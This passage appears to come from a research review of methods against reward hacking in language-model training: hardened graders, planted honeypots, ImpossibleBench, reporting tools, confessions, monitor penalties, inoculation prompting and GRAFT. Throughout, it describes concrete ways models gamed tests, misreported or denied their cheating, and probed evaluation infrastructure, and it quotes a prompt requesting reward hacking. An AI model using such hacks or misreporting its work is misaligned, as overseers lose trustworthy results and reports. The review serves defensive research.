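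In one task, the model had to write a faster program for averaging a large array on a graphics processor. The first attack overwrote the saved reference answers with zeros and returned zeros. After a patch, the hacker read the saved answers and submitted them. After a second patch, it altered the reference program, which the fixer then locked away. The next attack returned correct results during the accuracy check and zeros during the speed test. When the fixer made the grader check every timed run, the hacker computed one correct answer and reused it, which worked because every run had the same input. The fifth patch supplied a new input for each run, and three further attacks failed.

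A patch can also block honest solutions. On another task, a patch passed all 11 known solutions, but a new solver then wrote a valid program with an extra file that the patch no longer sent to the grader. The third check caught this, and the fixer corrected it. When Zeng and colleagues turned off all three checks, cheating with the grader's code fell slightly further, to 57.5%. A developer who counted only blocked attacks would have preferred that version, but honest success also fell, to 71.2%.

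They have not yet used the loop during reinforcement learning, so its effect on what a model learns is unknown.

### Environments with planted hacks

A developer can also plant a hack to measure how often models use it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 text games. The researchers gave the model a simulated file system that contained, depending on the game, a hidden solution, source code with an exploitable bug, the opponent's instructions, or a file that let the model insert text into what the opponent read. Because the researchers had planted each hack, a program could record its use without anyone interpreting the model's behaviour.

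*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 coding tasks. It added a folder holding the reference solution and the tests, as if somebody had left it there by mistake, and logged every access. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on reading the folder reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened them in 16.3% of runs despite the ban. GLM-5.2 ran the files and reasoned that the ban covered only reading them.

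These rates are lower bounds, because the logs record only the planted hacks. Developers using this method would still have to search the environment for accidental flaws. The method could help test a monitor, though, because the developer knows exactly which runs the monitor should flag. In training, the developer would have to withhold the reward from any run that used a planted hack, or the model would learn to look for more of them.

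### Security practice and the advice on causal failure

Most of these measures look like ordinary computer security. Several follow principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 for protecting computer systems. One is to give a program only the access it needs, as when a developer makes tests read-only. Another is to refuse by default, as Thaman's grader does with malformed output. A third is to avoid relying on the attacker's ignorance of a defence's design. Zeng and colleagues' method fits this principle because their hacker can read the grader's code, but they say they allow this to help a weaker model find flaws.

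That third principle conflicts with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where Garrabrant's main suggestion against adversaries was to keep the proxy secret. Zeng's results partly support both. Secrecy helped: Opus 5 cheated successfully in 12.1% of attempts without the grader's code and 63.1% with it. But when the hacker in the loop could not read the code either, the finished environments were far weaker, and Opus 5 could cheat in 91.2% of attempts once it had the code. Secrecy is most useful as an added protection for a grader that someone has already attacked with full knowledge of how it works.

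The vocabulary also comes from security. Thaman describes a "threat model", Zeng and colleagues look for "trust boundaries", and Roth and colleagues call their planted files honeypots. Shared vocabulary is only moderate evidence of a source, and the developers give more immediate reasons for their fixes. Baker and colleagues patched what their monitor detected. Anthropic says it found "empirically" that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Neither cites Garrabrant or mentions a Goodhart category as a reason for a patch, and neither Thaman nor Zeng's team cites the taxonomy.

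Machine learning had its own precedent, since the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues included sandboxing and planted vulnerabilities. Baker and colleagues cite that list as background on reward hacking and on overseeing capable models, but not as a source for their patches.

Garrabrant's advice on causal failure is the closest to hardening in its reasoning. A model that edits the tests raises the measure without improving the code, and locking the tests prevents this. But Garrabrant was advising the person using the proxy, and he did not suggest restricting what others can do to it. A developer could follow his advice exactly, by confirming that working code makes tests pass and rewarding only attempts that pass, and still leave the test files editable.

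The taxonomy has no counterpart to separating the grader, locking the tests or planting hacks. Removing leaked answers and test files matches the advice on secrecy, but without a documented link. Most teachers would have thought of the same precaution, so developers could have reached it without the taxonomy.

### Could a taxonomy direct the search?

An engineer who patches one hack at a time doesn't need Goodhart categories. For example, if a transcript shows that a program exited with code 0 before the tests ran, the patch is to require evidence that every test finished. The patch is the same whether the engineer calls the hack causal, calls it adversarial or doesn't classify it.

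A defender of the taxonomy could reply that it is useful earlier, for deciding which flaws to look for before any model has found them. Anthropic had more flagged environments than its reviewers could handle, so a good order of search would have helped a lot. The causal category does suggest a useful question, which is how the model could change the score without improving the code. Someone at OpenAI who had checked every way of doing this might have noticed that the tests depended on libraries the model could edit, which Baker's team instead learned from the model.

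However, a security engineer would ask nearly the same question about any system when listing everything an attacker can reach, and the question is too broad for ranking the answers. Thaman's six types of exploit are narrower and can be ranked by frequency. The most common was skipping or faking required steps, at 31% of exploits, followed by reading leaked information, at 24%.

Even an order based on counts may not last. In the text games, o3 used the hidden solution in 29.1% of trials and never read its opponent's instructions, while GLM-5.1 used the solution in 10% and read the instructions in 60%. With Zeng's list of known exploits, Opus 5's success rose from 69.9% to 95.4% in the original environments. Once the grader was separate, its success fell from 30.1% to 18.3% with the same list, perhaps because the list directed it towards exploits that no longer worked. The list contained specific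 recipes, and a general category might stay useful for longer. Zeng and colleagues also compared their loop with a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected beforehand, using the same kinds of checks on the patch. Opus 5 with the grader's code succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after the single repair and 63.1% after the loop, but the single repair cost only about a sixth as much.

The reply is plausible, but the evidence favours looking for flaws again after every patch over planning the search in advance. A company with a backlog of environments to review could test the reply with fairly little effort. Reviewers would check half the environments in the order the categories suggest and the other half in order of past hack counts, then compare how many real flaws they found per hour.

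## Allowing the model to report failure

Hardening works when a task has an honest solution, because the model can still earn the reward by finding it. But some tasks have no honest solution, for example because a test contradicts the instructions or a required tool doesn't work. If the grader rewards only passing, only hacks can earn a reward on these tasks.

### What a broken task teaches

As shown earlier, when one of eight attempts hacks the tests and the other seven get a reward of 0, the update weights the hack by +0.875. If the task is impossible, the model may correctly say so in one of those seven attempts, but the update still weights that attempt by −0.125, like any other failure. Without the hack, all eight rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the task.

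Something like this happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then looked for causes in its training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some earned reward for it, including one that broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. *What Happened*, a blog account of the incident, says OpenAI had accidentally trained models on impossible tasks at least twice from May 8. One task asked for a spreadsheet full of links in an environment without internet access.

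The evaluation had the same flaw. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, notes that the evaluation included 198 tasks no model had solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of what the agents discussed on a channel they had improvised. OpenAI's post-mortem listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns behind the incident.

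### Instructions, tools and rewards

The simplest way to let a model report failure is to include an instruction in the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a typical one, which tells the model that if the tests look unsatisfiable or contradict the specification, it should implement the specification faithfully and report the problem. A developer can also provide a tool that flags the task to a person. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so a company that uses somebody else's model can adopt both. During training, a developer can go further and reward accurate reports of failure.

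The alternative is to find broken tasks without relying on the model to report them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes "task-health judges", models that classified tasks on which every attempt had failed as hard, underspecified, broken or wrongly graded. Other judges looked for hacks among the attempts that passed. This approach doesn't depend on the trained model's honesty, but the judges have to infer from the records problems that the model may have already detected.

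### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how models behave when they can pass tests only by cheating. It took tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (contest problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real code repositories), and used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change gives a single test a wrong expected value, such as 3 when the right answer is 2. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds a second that contradicts it, so the code must return both 2 and 3 for the same input.

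For the repository tasks, the researchers checked whether the original correct solution and the unchanged code both failed the altered tests. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because at least one of the two passed. That left 349 repository tasks and 103 contest problems, each in both versions. The researchers could not check the contest problems this way because they have no standard solutions.

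The instructions told models to follow the specification over the tests, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks but 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. To pass one test that required a value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string.

Stricter prompts sharply reduced cheating on the contest problems. The loosest prompt asked the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop if a test was flawed and explain why. On the conflicting version of the problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable problems. The effect was much smaller on the repository tasks, where GPT-5's cheating rate was 66% under a looser prompt and 54% under a strict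 one, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 55% and 50%.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also made the models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance. It worked well against cheating by Opus 4.1, which mostly edited the tests, and less well against cheating by the OpenAI models, which also used other methods.

In their last change, Zhong and colleagues let the model end the run immediately by submitting the string "flag_for_human_intervention". Without this option, a model that failed the tests got the errors back and had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, even under the strict prompt. With it, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting repository tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's fell much less. Performance on the solvable tasks dropped slightly, probably because models sometimes gave up on them.

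Giving the OpenAI models the option to stop was much more effective than telling them to stop. The experiment doesn't explain why Opus 4.1 differed. It also used finished models, and a model given the option during training might learn something different from one given it afterwards.

### A reporting tool for newer models

Gomez ran a similar test in 2026 with eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It used nine problems from *EvilGenie* whose tests or checkers were wrong by accident, so an agent could solve each problem correctly and still fail. Some agents got a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, some got a written policy against hacking, some got both, and another group got one extra sentence in the prompt.

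| What the agents had | Runs with a hack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against hacking | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and the two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining hacking. The share of problems solved barely changed (50.6% against 52.5%). Agents had always been free to mention a defect in their final answer, but they seldom did. They raised a concern in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of all runs, and in their final answers in 11.8%.

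There are three reasons to be cautious about the size of the drop. Gomez kept only models that hacked in at least 8% of baseline runs, so 23.6% is not typical of current models. The test used only nine problems, and hacking rates on them ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. The prompt also encouraged agents to use the tool by telling them that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests.

Anthropic measures hacking on impossible tasks before it releases a model. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

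| Impossible task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less throughout and responded better to the instruction, which seems to have had no effect on Opus 4.6 in the screen tasks. After the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic added another such test, a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules.

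Other results on instructions are mixed. In *BAITBENCH*, where agents hacked in 57.1% of judged runs, a prompt about the validity of the work lowered the rate by only about six points. A definition worked better in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026). GPT-6 Astra was told to beat a top chess program, which is practically impossible without help, in a test of "your ability". It secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When a linked file defined ability as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games, and lost. Hoang suspects the original wording was ambiguous. If so, some apparent hacking on impossible tasks is a misunderstanding that a clearer prompt can remove.

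### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI built the exit into training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes placing the model in tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarding it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. There were three kinds:

- Coding tasks had an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large for it.
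- Tasks that required a tool, such as a web browser, had the tool switched off or returning errors.
- Requests lacked something essential, such as the image that the user was asking about.

OpenAI chose these settings because its earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive in them, for instance by making up findings when the browser was broken. It then measured how often GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 gave deceptive answers.

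| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside set of unanswerable questions, where o3 abstained on 44% of the questions where it should have and GPT-5 on 53%. In a large sample representative of real conversations, a monitor reading the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI's figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from this training.

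In *ImpossibleBench*, published two months later, GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the conflicting repository tasks. A plausible reason is that most of OpenAI's infeasible tasks offered no convincing way to pass, whereas a model can pass a contradictory test by cheating. The training may not explain why GPT-5 used the stop option so readily, since o3 used it nearly as readily and the system card presents the training as new to GPT-5.

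OpenAI has kept the idea. After the Hugging Face incident, according to Gomez, it proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

### Asking the model afterwards

A developer could also let the model finish and then ask whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this in its July 2026 study. Five models each made 475 attempts at tasks that required hacking into a simulated system to find a hidden string. Besides the two cheating rates given earlier, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) lists 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

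Constantin writes that most models, when asked, "would not admit they had done anything wrong". AISI's own page, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reports only that models "did not consistently acknowledge" their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. A model can admit an action and still defend it, and some described forbidden actions as permitted, perhaps sincerely. The page therefore supports the claim that self-reports are unreliable, but not quite the claim that most models denied what they did.

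AISI is a good source for this because it had no model of its own to defend, checked its automated monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, and presents its rates as lower bounds. In its most striking case, the model was given a task that was accidentally impossible. It kept going and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

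Newer models misreport too. Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. The graders flagged this, but when peralice first skimmed the runs, the work looked honest and the flags looked like mistakes.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to report its failures honestly. The model first answers as usual, then receives a system message requesting a confession that lists every requirement the answer should have met, analyzes whether it met them, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to hacking a test keeps the reward for the hack and earns another for the admission.

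Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of answers. Since this counts all answers, the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in 40% of answers, for example, it would have left 11% of its violations unconfessed (4.4/40).

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model would not hack the confession's grader as well. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, hacking earns more reward. If a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the grader verifies it more than half the time. Verification should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it hacked the test.

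In one experiment that supports this, the model had to write sentences of set lengths. A weak judge, which was bad at counting words, graded both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

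The argument is weaker for a model that denies everything, because "I followed all the instructions" is as hard to check as the answer itself, while a detailed admission is easy to check. If the judge usually believes such denials, a capable model could learn which violations it can safely omit. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly about the objectives it lists and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

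OpenAI says that confessions also don't stop hacking. A hack still earns as much reward as before. Confessions help only if the developer acts on them, for example by repairing the environments where they reveal hacking. At that stage, the method was only a small-scale proof of concept.

### Paying more for a report than for a pass

A 2026 proposal, which nobody has tested, would give a model the highest reward for reporting that a training task is hackable and explaining how. If reviewers accepted the report, the model would get more reward than for a pass, say 1.1 instead of 1. As evidence, the model would submit two nearly identical bad answers, one with the hack and one without, and show that only the one with the hack passes. Several model judges would check the demonstration, and a human security expert would confirm it.

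The danger is that the model learns to report sound tasks as hackable. Let p be the chance that reviewers accept a false report, and q the chance that an honest attempt passes. An honest attempt earns q on average. If a rejected report earns nothing, a false one earns 1.1p, so false reporting pays better when:

p > q/1.1

Penalizing rejected reports raises the threshold. With a penalty of 1, a false report earns 1.1p − (1 − p), which exceeds q when p > (q + 1)/2.1.

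| Chance that an honest attempt passes | False reports win above (no penalty) | False reports win above (penalty of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 71% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 50% |

Without a penalty, reviewers have to be very accurate on exactly the hard tasks that developers most want to train on.

The proposal is more lenient than either column. After an occasional mistaken report, the model would get the same task again without the option to report. A false report then earns 1.1p + (1 − p)q, which is more than q for any p above zero, so the model risks nothing by reporting before it attempts the task. The proposal would penalise models that do this too often, and would include some tasks known to be secure to catch them. Given this payoff, these safeguards seem essential.

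Reviewers must also accept true reports. If a hack always earns 1 and reviewers accept a share r of true reports, reporting beats hacking only when 1.1r > 1, so r must exceed 91%. A larger bonus B would relax this but make false reports more attractive. To satisfy both conditions without a penalty, B has to lie between 1/r and q/p, which is possible only if:

p < q × r

For q = 5% and r = 95%, reviewers could accept at most 4.75% of false reports, whatever the bonus.

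Gomez's agents filed 154 reports, and 153 named the real defect. This is encouraging evidence about r but almost no evidence about p, because every problem on which the agents had the reporting tool was defective, and they received no reward for reporting.

The bonus alone would not quickly eliminate hacking either. If one of eight attempts reports the flaw, one hacks it and six fail, the average reward is 2.1/8 = 0.26. The update weights the report by +0.84 and the hack by +0.74, so training still reinforces both. Repairing the environment after the first accepted report would help more. However, rewarding reports would also give the model practice at finding exploits, a skill that a less honest model or user could misuse. Advocates of the scheme offer it as a replacement for inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model that the hack is allowed.

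### A better proxy or a different idea?

For regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant advised using a proxy more tightly correlated with the goal. Rewarding honest reports of failure arguably does this. Developers prefer an accurate report to a hack, so a reward that is higher for the report is a better proxy.

The argument is true, but it applies to almost any sensible change to a grader. Correcting a typo in an answer key, for example, also makes the reward track the goal more closely. Advice that general could not have led anyone specifically to allowing the model to report failure. The regressional mechanism is also absent. Noise makes the best-scoring attempt somewhat worse than it looks, but on an impossible task every passing attempt is worthless, and more precise tests would not change that.

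Developers would repair or discard a task they knew was broken. Rewarding reports matters when they don't know, because the model may have noticed the defect. Neither *Goodhart Taxonomy* nor the list of ten remedies that Amodei and colleagues published in 2016 includes getting such information from the system being optimised. The stop option, the reporting tool and the reward for admitting failure each get the grade "no counterpart".

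Confessions are a closer match, because they are a second measure that doesn't affect the reward for the answer, much like the one Garrabrant recommended for checking a choice. But he wanted the second measure's errors to be independent of the first's, and here the same model writes both the answer and the confession. Barak and colleagues call the reward model a "proxy" for goodness but don't mention Goodhart, and their argument depends on honesty being easier than lying, which is not an idea from the taxonomy. The match is therefore loose and unlinked.

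The reasons that developers and researchers give come from outside the Goodhart categories. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on infeasible tasks because earlier models had bluffed when given them. Zhong and colleagues begin with a programmer's complaint that an AI assistant had deleted a test file. They take the idea of altering tests from mutation testing, in which software engineers introduce small errors into code to see whether the tests catch them. Gomez draws on whistleblowing and on situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to change the circumstances in which people offend. Machine learning also had a precedent. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input, given how much worse an error would be than a refusal.

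## Changing what the model learns from hacks

The fixes described so far try to stop hacks from earning reward, but a few usually still earn it. Developers can also try to limit what the model learns from those hacks. They can penalise or discard attempts that a monitor flags, tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, or confine what it learns from the hack to parameters that they later delete.

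### Penalties and screening

Here a monitor flags suspected hacks before each training update. The monitor may be a language-model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being trained. The developer then either subtracts a penalty from the flagged attempt's reward or drops the attempt from the update, which researchers call screening.

Suppose that one of eight attempts solves a problem, one hacks the tests and six fail. If the monitor flags only the hack, the update weights come out as follows:

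| Treatment of the hack | Average reward | Weight on the solution | Weight on the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Penalty of 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Screening | 0.14 | +0.86 | No update |

A penalty trains the model to avoid the hack, while screening only stops the hack from being reinforced. Screening does less damage when the monitor wrongly flags a solution, because the solution drops out of the update, whereas a penalty of 2 would train the model to avoid it. Penalties can also teach a model to hack in less detectable ways, because a hack that the monitor misses keeps its full reward. Baker and colleagues found this when they penalised suspicious reasoning.

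### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the reward alone and changes the prompt. The procedure that Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) set out in *Inoculation Prompting* has four steps:

1. The developer identifies a hack that training is likely to reinforce.
2. The developer writes several instructions that request the hack, and picks the one that makes the untrained model hack most often.
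3. Training goes ahead with that instruction added to every prompt.
4. At release the developer removes the instruction, and may add one that asks for honest solutions.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming answers that all special-cased a visible test. The instruction added to the training prompts asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. Once they removed the instruction, the model hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, probably because it still learned from the bad answers to follow instructions and write valid code.

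In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers with the instruction in its prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt, which describes known hacks, such as exiting with a success code before the tests run, and adds: "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity." The stated reason is that hacking will help the developers understand their environments.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that asking for a hack stops the model from learning it because the instruction makes the hack less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The arithmetic of training supports this. If a model gives some answer with probability p, one training step on that answer raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the model would hack 2% of the time under an ordinary prompt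 and 90% of the time when asked to, the increase is proportional to 0.98 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

Tan and colleagues showed the effect most clearly in a toy case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every prompt. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals, so it had learned the habit that the instruction did not mention.

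The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues got good results by telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct, and much worse results with "respond as if". Their rule is to pick the instruction that most strongly elicits the bad behaviour, which helps but is noisy. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it inoculated against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, the rule failed because the untrained model did not follow any of the instructions.

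### Anthropic's experiment and its use in production

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training rewards or demonstrates bad behaviour on a narrow task and the model then also behaves badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in a realistic production set-up, then misbehaved outside those tasks too, including by deceiving people and sabotaging research. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, this misbehaviour varied between settings and looked more like a general tendency to behave badly than the pursuit of one goal.

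According to Dubiński, ordinary safety training afterwards removed the misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, so the chat-like results were misleading.

Inoculation worked better. When the training prompts included an instruction permitting hacks and the tests did not, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. That figure measures how far the bad behaviour spread, not how often the model hacks. For this to work, the model also had to produce its own answers under the instruction. When the team instead rewrote the prompts of finished episodes to permit hacking and fine-tuned a model on the edited episodes, the model still became misaligned, especially on the agent tests.

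MacDiarmid's team recommended inoculation for production training and wrote that Anthropic had started using it. The *Sabotage Risk Report* confirms that Anthropic used it for Opus 4.6 "in our highest-risk settings", as one of several measures against reward hacking. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) says that inoculation served as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not published a comparison of either model with and without inoculation, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

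### Earlier experiments on fine-tuning

The idea came from a control experiment. Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without being asked, and found that the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. For comparison, they trained other models on the same code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models seemed normal in the tests. Betley's team reasoned that an innocent request explains the insecure code, so the model doesn't have to become malicious to write it.

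Tan and colleagues identify this control as a kind of inoculation, and Wichers and colleagues cite it as showing that the method prevents emergent misalignment. The two teams were working at the same time, and Daniel Tan suggested the name when they discovered they were testing the same idea.

Wichers and colleagues also list older work on making a model's behaviour depend on a label. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues trained a language model with control codes that set the style of its text, and in 2023 Korbak and colleagues tagged training text as good or bad so that users could ask for the good kind. Inoculation resembles these methods, except that the developer describes the bad behaviour in a sentence instead of labelling individual examples.

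### Three fixes compared on one small model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared penalties, screening and inoculation on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The model had to solve hard programming problems, and the grader ran a function, "run_tests", that the model could redefine in its answer. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training without a fix, it hacked in 79% of evaluation attempts and, in another 14%, solved the problem but still overwrote the tests.

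The researchers ran each fix three times, with several monitors. The perfect monitor in the table knew which attempts were hacks.

| Fix | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 79% of attempts hacked |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% |
| Screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% |
| Penalty, probe | 0% |
| Screening, probe | One run of three learned to hack |
| Screening, language-model judge | Two runs of three learned to hack |
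| Inoculation | Little hacking in some runs, almost constant hacking in others |

Even perfect screening let a little hacking return, because it removed every full hack but kept correct solutions that also overwrote the tests. Training therefore still rewarded a closely related behaviour. Inoculation was the least predictable fix, and the instruction that protected best against hacking also reduced the model's coding ability the most. This does not contradict MacDiarmid's result, because Wong's team counted hacks and did not test for wider misbehaviour.

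Three runs are too few for firm conclusions, and some of these results did not last. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a November 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, ran each fix ten times and trained for twice as long. Simple penalties from a probe or a judge failed in most runs. The monitors had been accurate on test data before training, but they lost accuracy as the model adapted to them. In three of the runs with a judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A developer therefore can't rely on a new judge to detect that the first one has stopped working.

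Monitors with random errors did better. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by flipping some of the true labels, which left the model no pattern to exploit. The simulated monitors, which were right 70% or 90% of the time, did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. This agrees with what Gupta and Joshi's survey found about random errors in graders.

Expected rewards explain some of these results. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. If the monitor misses 10% of hacks, a hack earns on average:

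0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, and that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the time, earns:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

More generally, let s be the honest success rate and a the monitor's accuracy. Honest work then pays better when:

a > 1 − s/2

If the model's success rate is 35%, the monitor must be right more than 82.5% of the time. That threshold rises to 90% at a success rate of 20%, the model's rate on the hard problems before training, and falls to about 76% at 49%, its rate on an easier set. Easier problems also helped in practice without a monitor, as the model learned to hack in only 60% of runs on the easier set, compared with all runs on the hard set.

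Larger penalties suppressed more hacking but also put more pressure on the model to fool the monitor. With the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs degenerated until almost all the model's answers were wrong. The researchers got much better results in two other environments, using a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. In one of these, the model earned reward for detail in short biographies and so invented facts. The improved judge cut this hacking by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. The researchers conclude that no fix eliminated hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design.

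### GRAFT

The monitor's verdict causes problems because it changes the reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged and instead use the verdict to decide which parameters learn from an attempt. They call this method Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT).

Before training, the developer adds two small sets of new neurons to every layer of the model, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, and freezes the original parameters. Both adapters are active when the model attempts a task. Each attempt updates both adapters unless the monitor flags it, in which case it updates only the forget adapter, at double strength to keep the total push towards the behaviour about the same. Between these attempts, the developer trains the model with only the retain adapter active, usually on separate tasks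 that it cannot hack. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The main test used Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle from *Countdown-Code*. The model returned both its solution and the function that tested it, so it could replace the test with one that always passed, remove a rule from the test, or swap in an easier puzzle. Ward and colleagues deliberately had the monitor flag only the first of these hacks. Under a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to remove a rule from it instead, in about 26% of attempts, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model honest.

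With GRAFT, the model used the flagged hack in up to 38% of attempts during training. Once the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it hacked in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before training, and its puzzle solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Hacks that the monitor could not detect never became common. Deleting an adapter was not enough on its own, because a model trained with both adapters but without the routing still hacked in about 22% of attempts.

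Ward and colleagues suggest that the unseen hacks stayed rare partly because a model that already earns full reward with a flagged hack gains nothing by finding another kind. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also helped in some smaller experiments where the unseen hacks did appear throughout training.

The largest test, on Qwen3-32B, used supervised fine-tuning on recorded coding sessions. Half the sessions contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When they told the trained model to hack, it hacked on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest sessions hacked on roughly 30%. The researchers note that refusing an explicit instruction is not always desirable. Without the instruction to hack, hacking rates were low for most methods. Each result came from a single training run.

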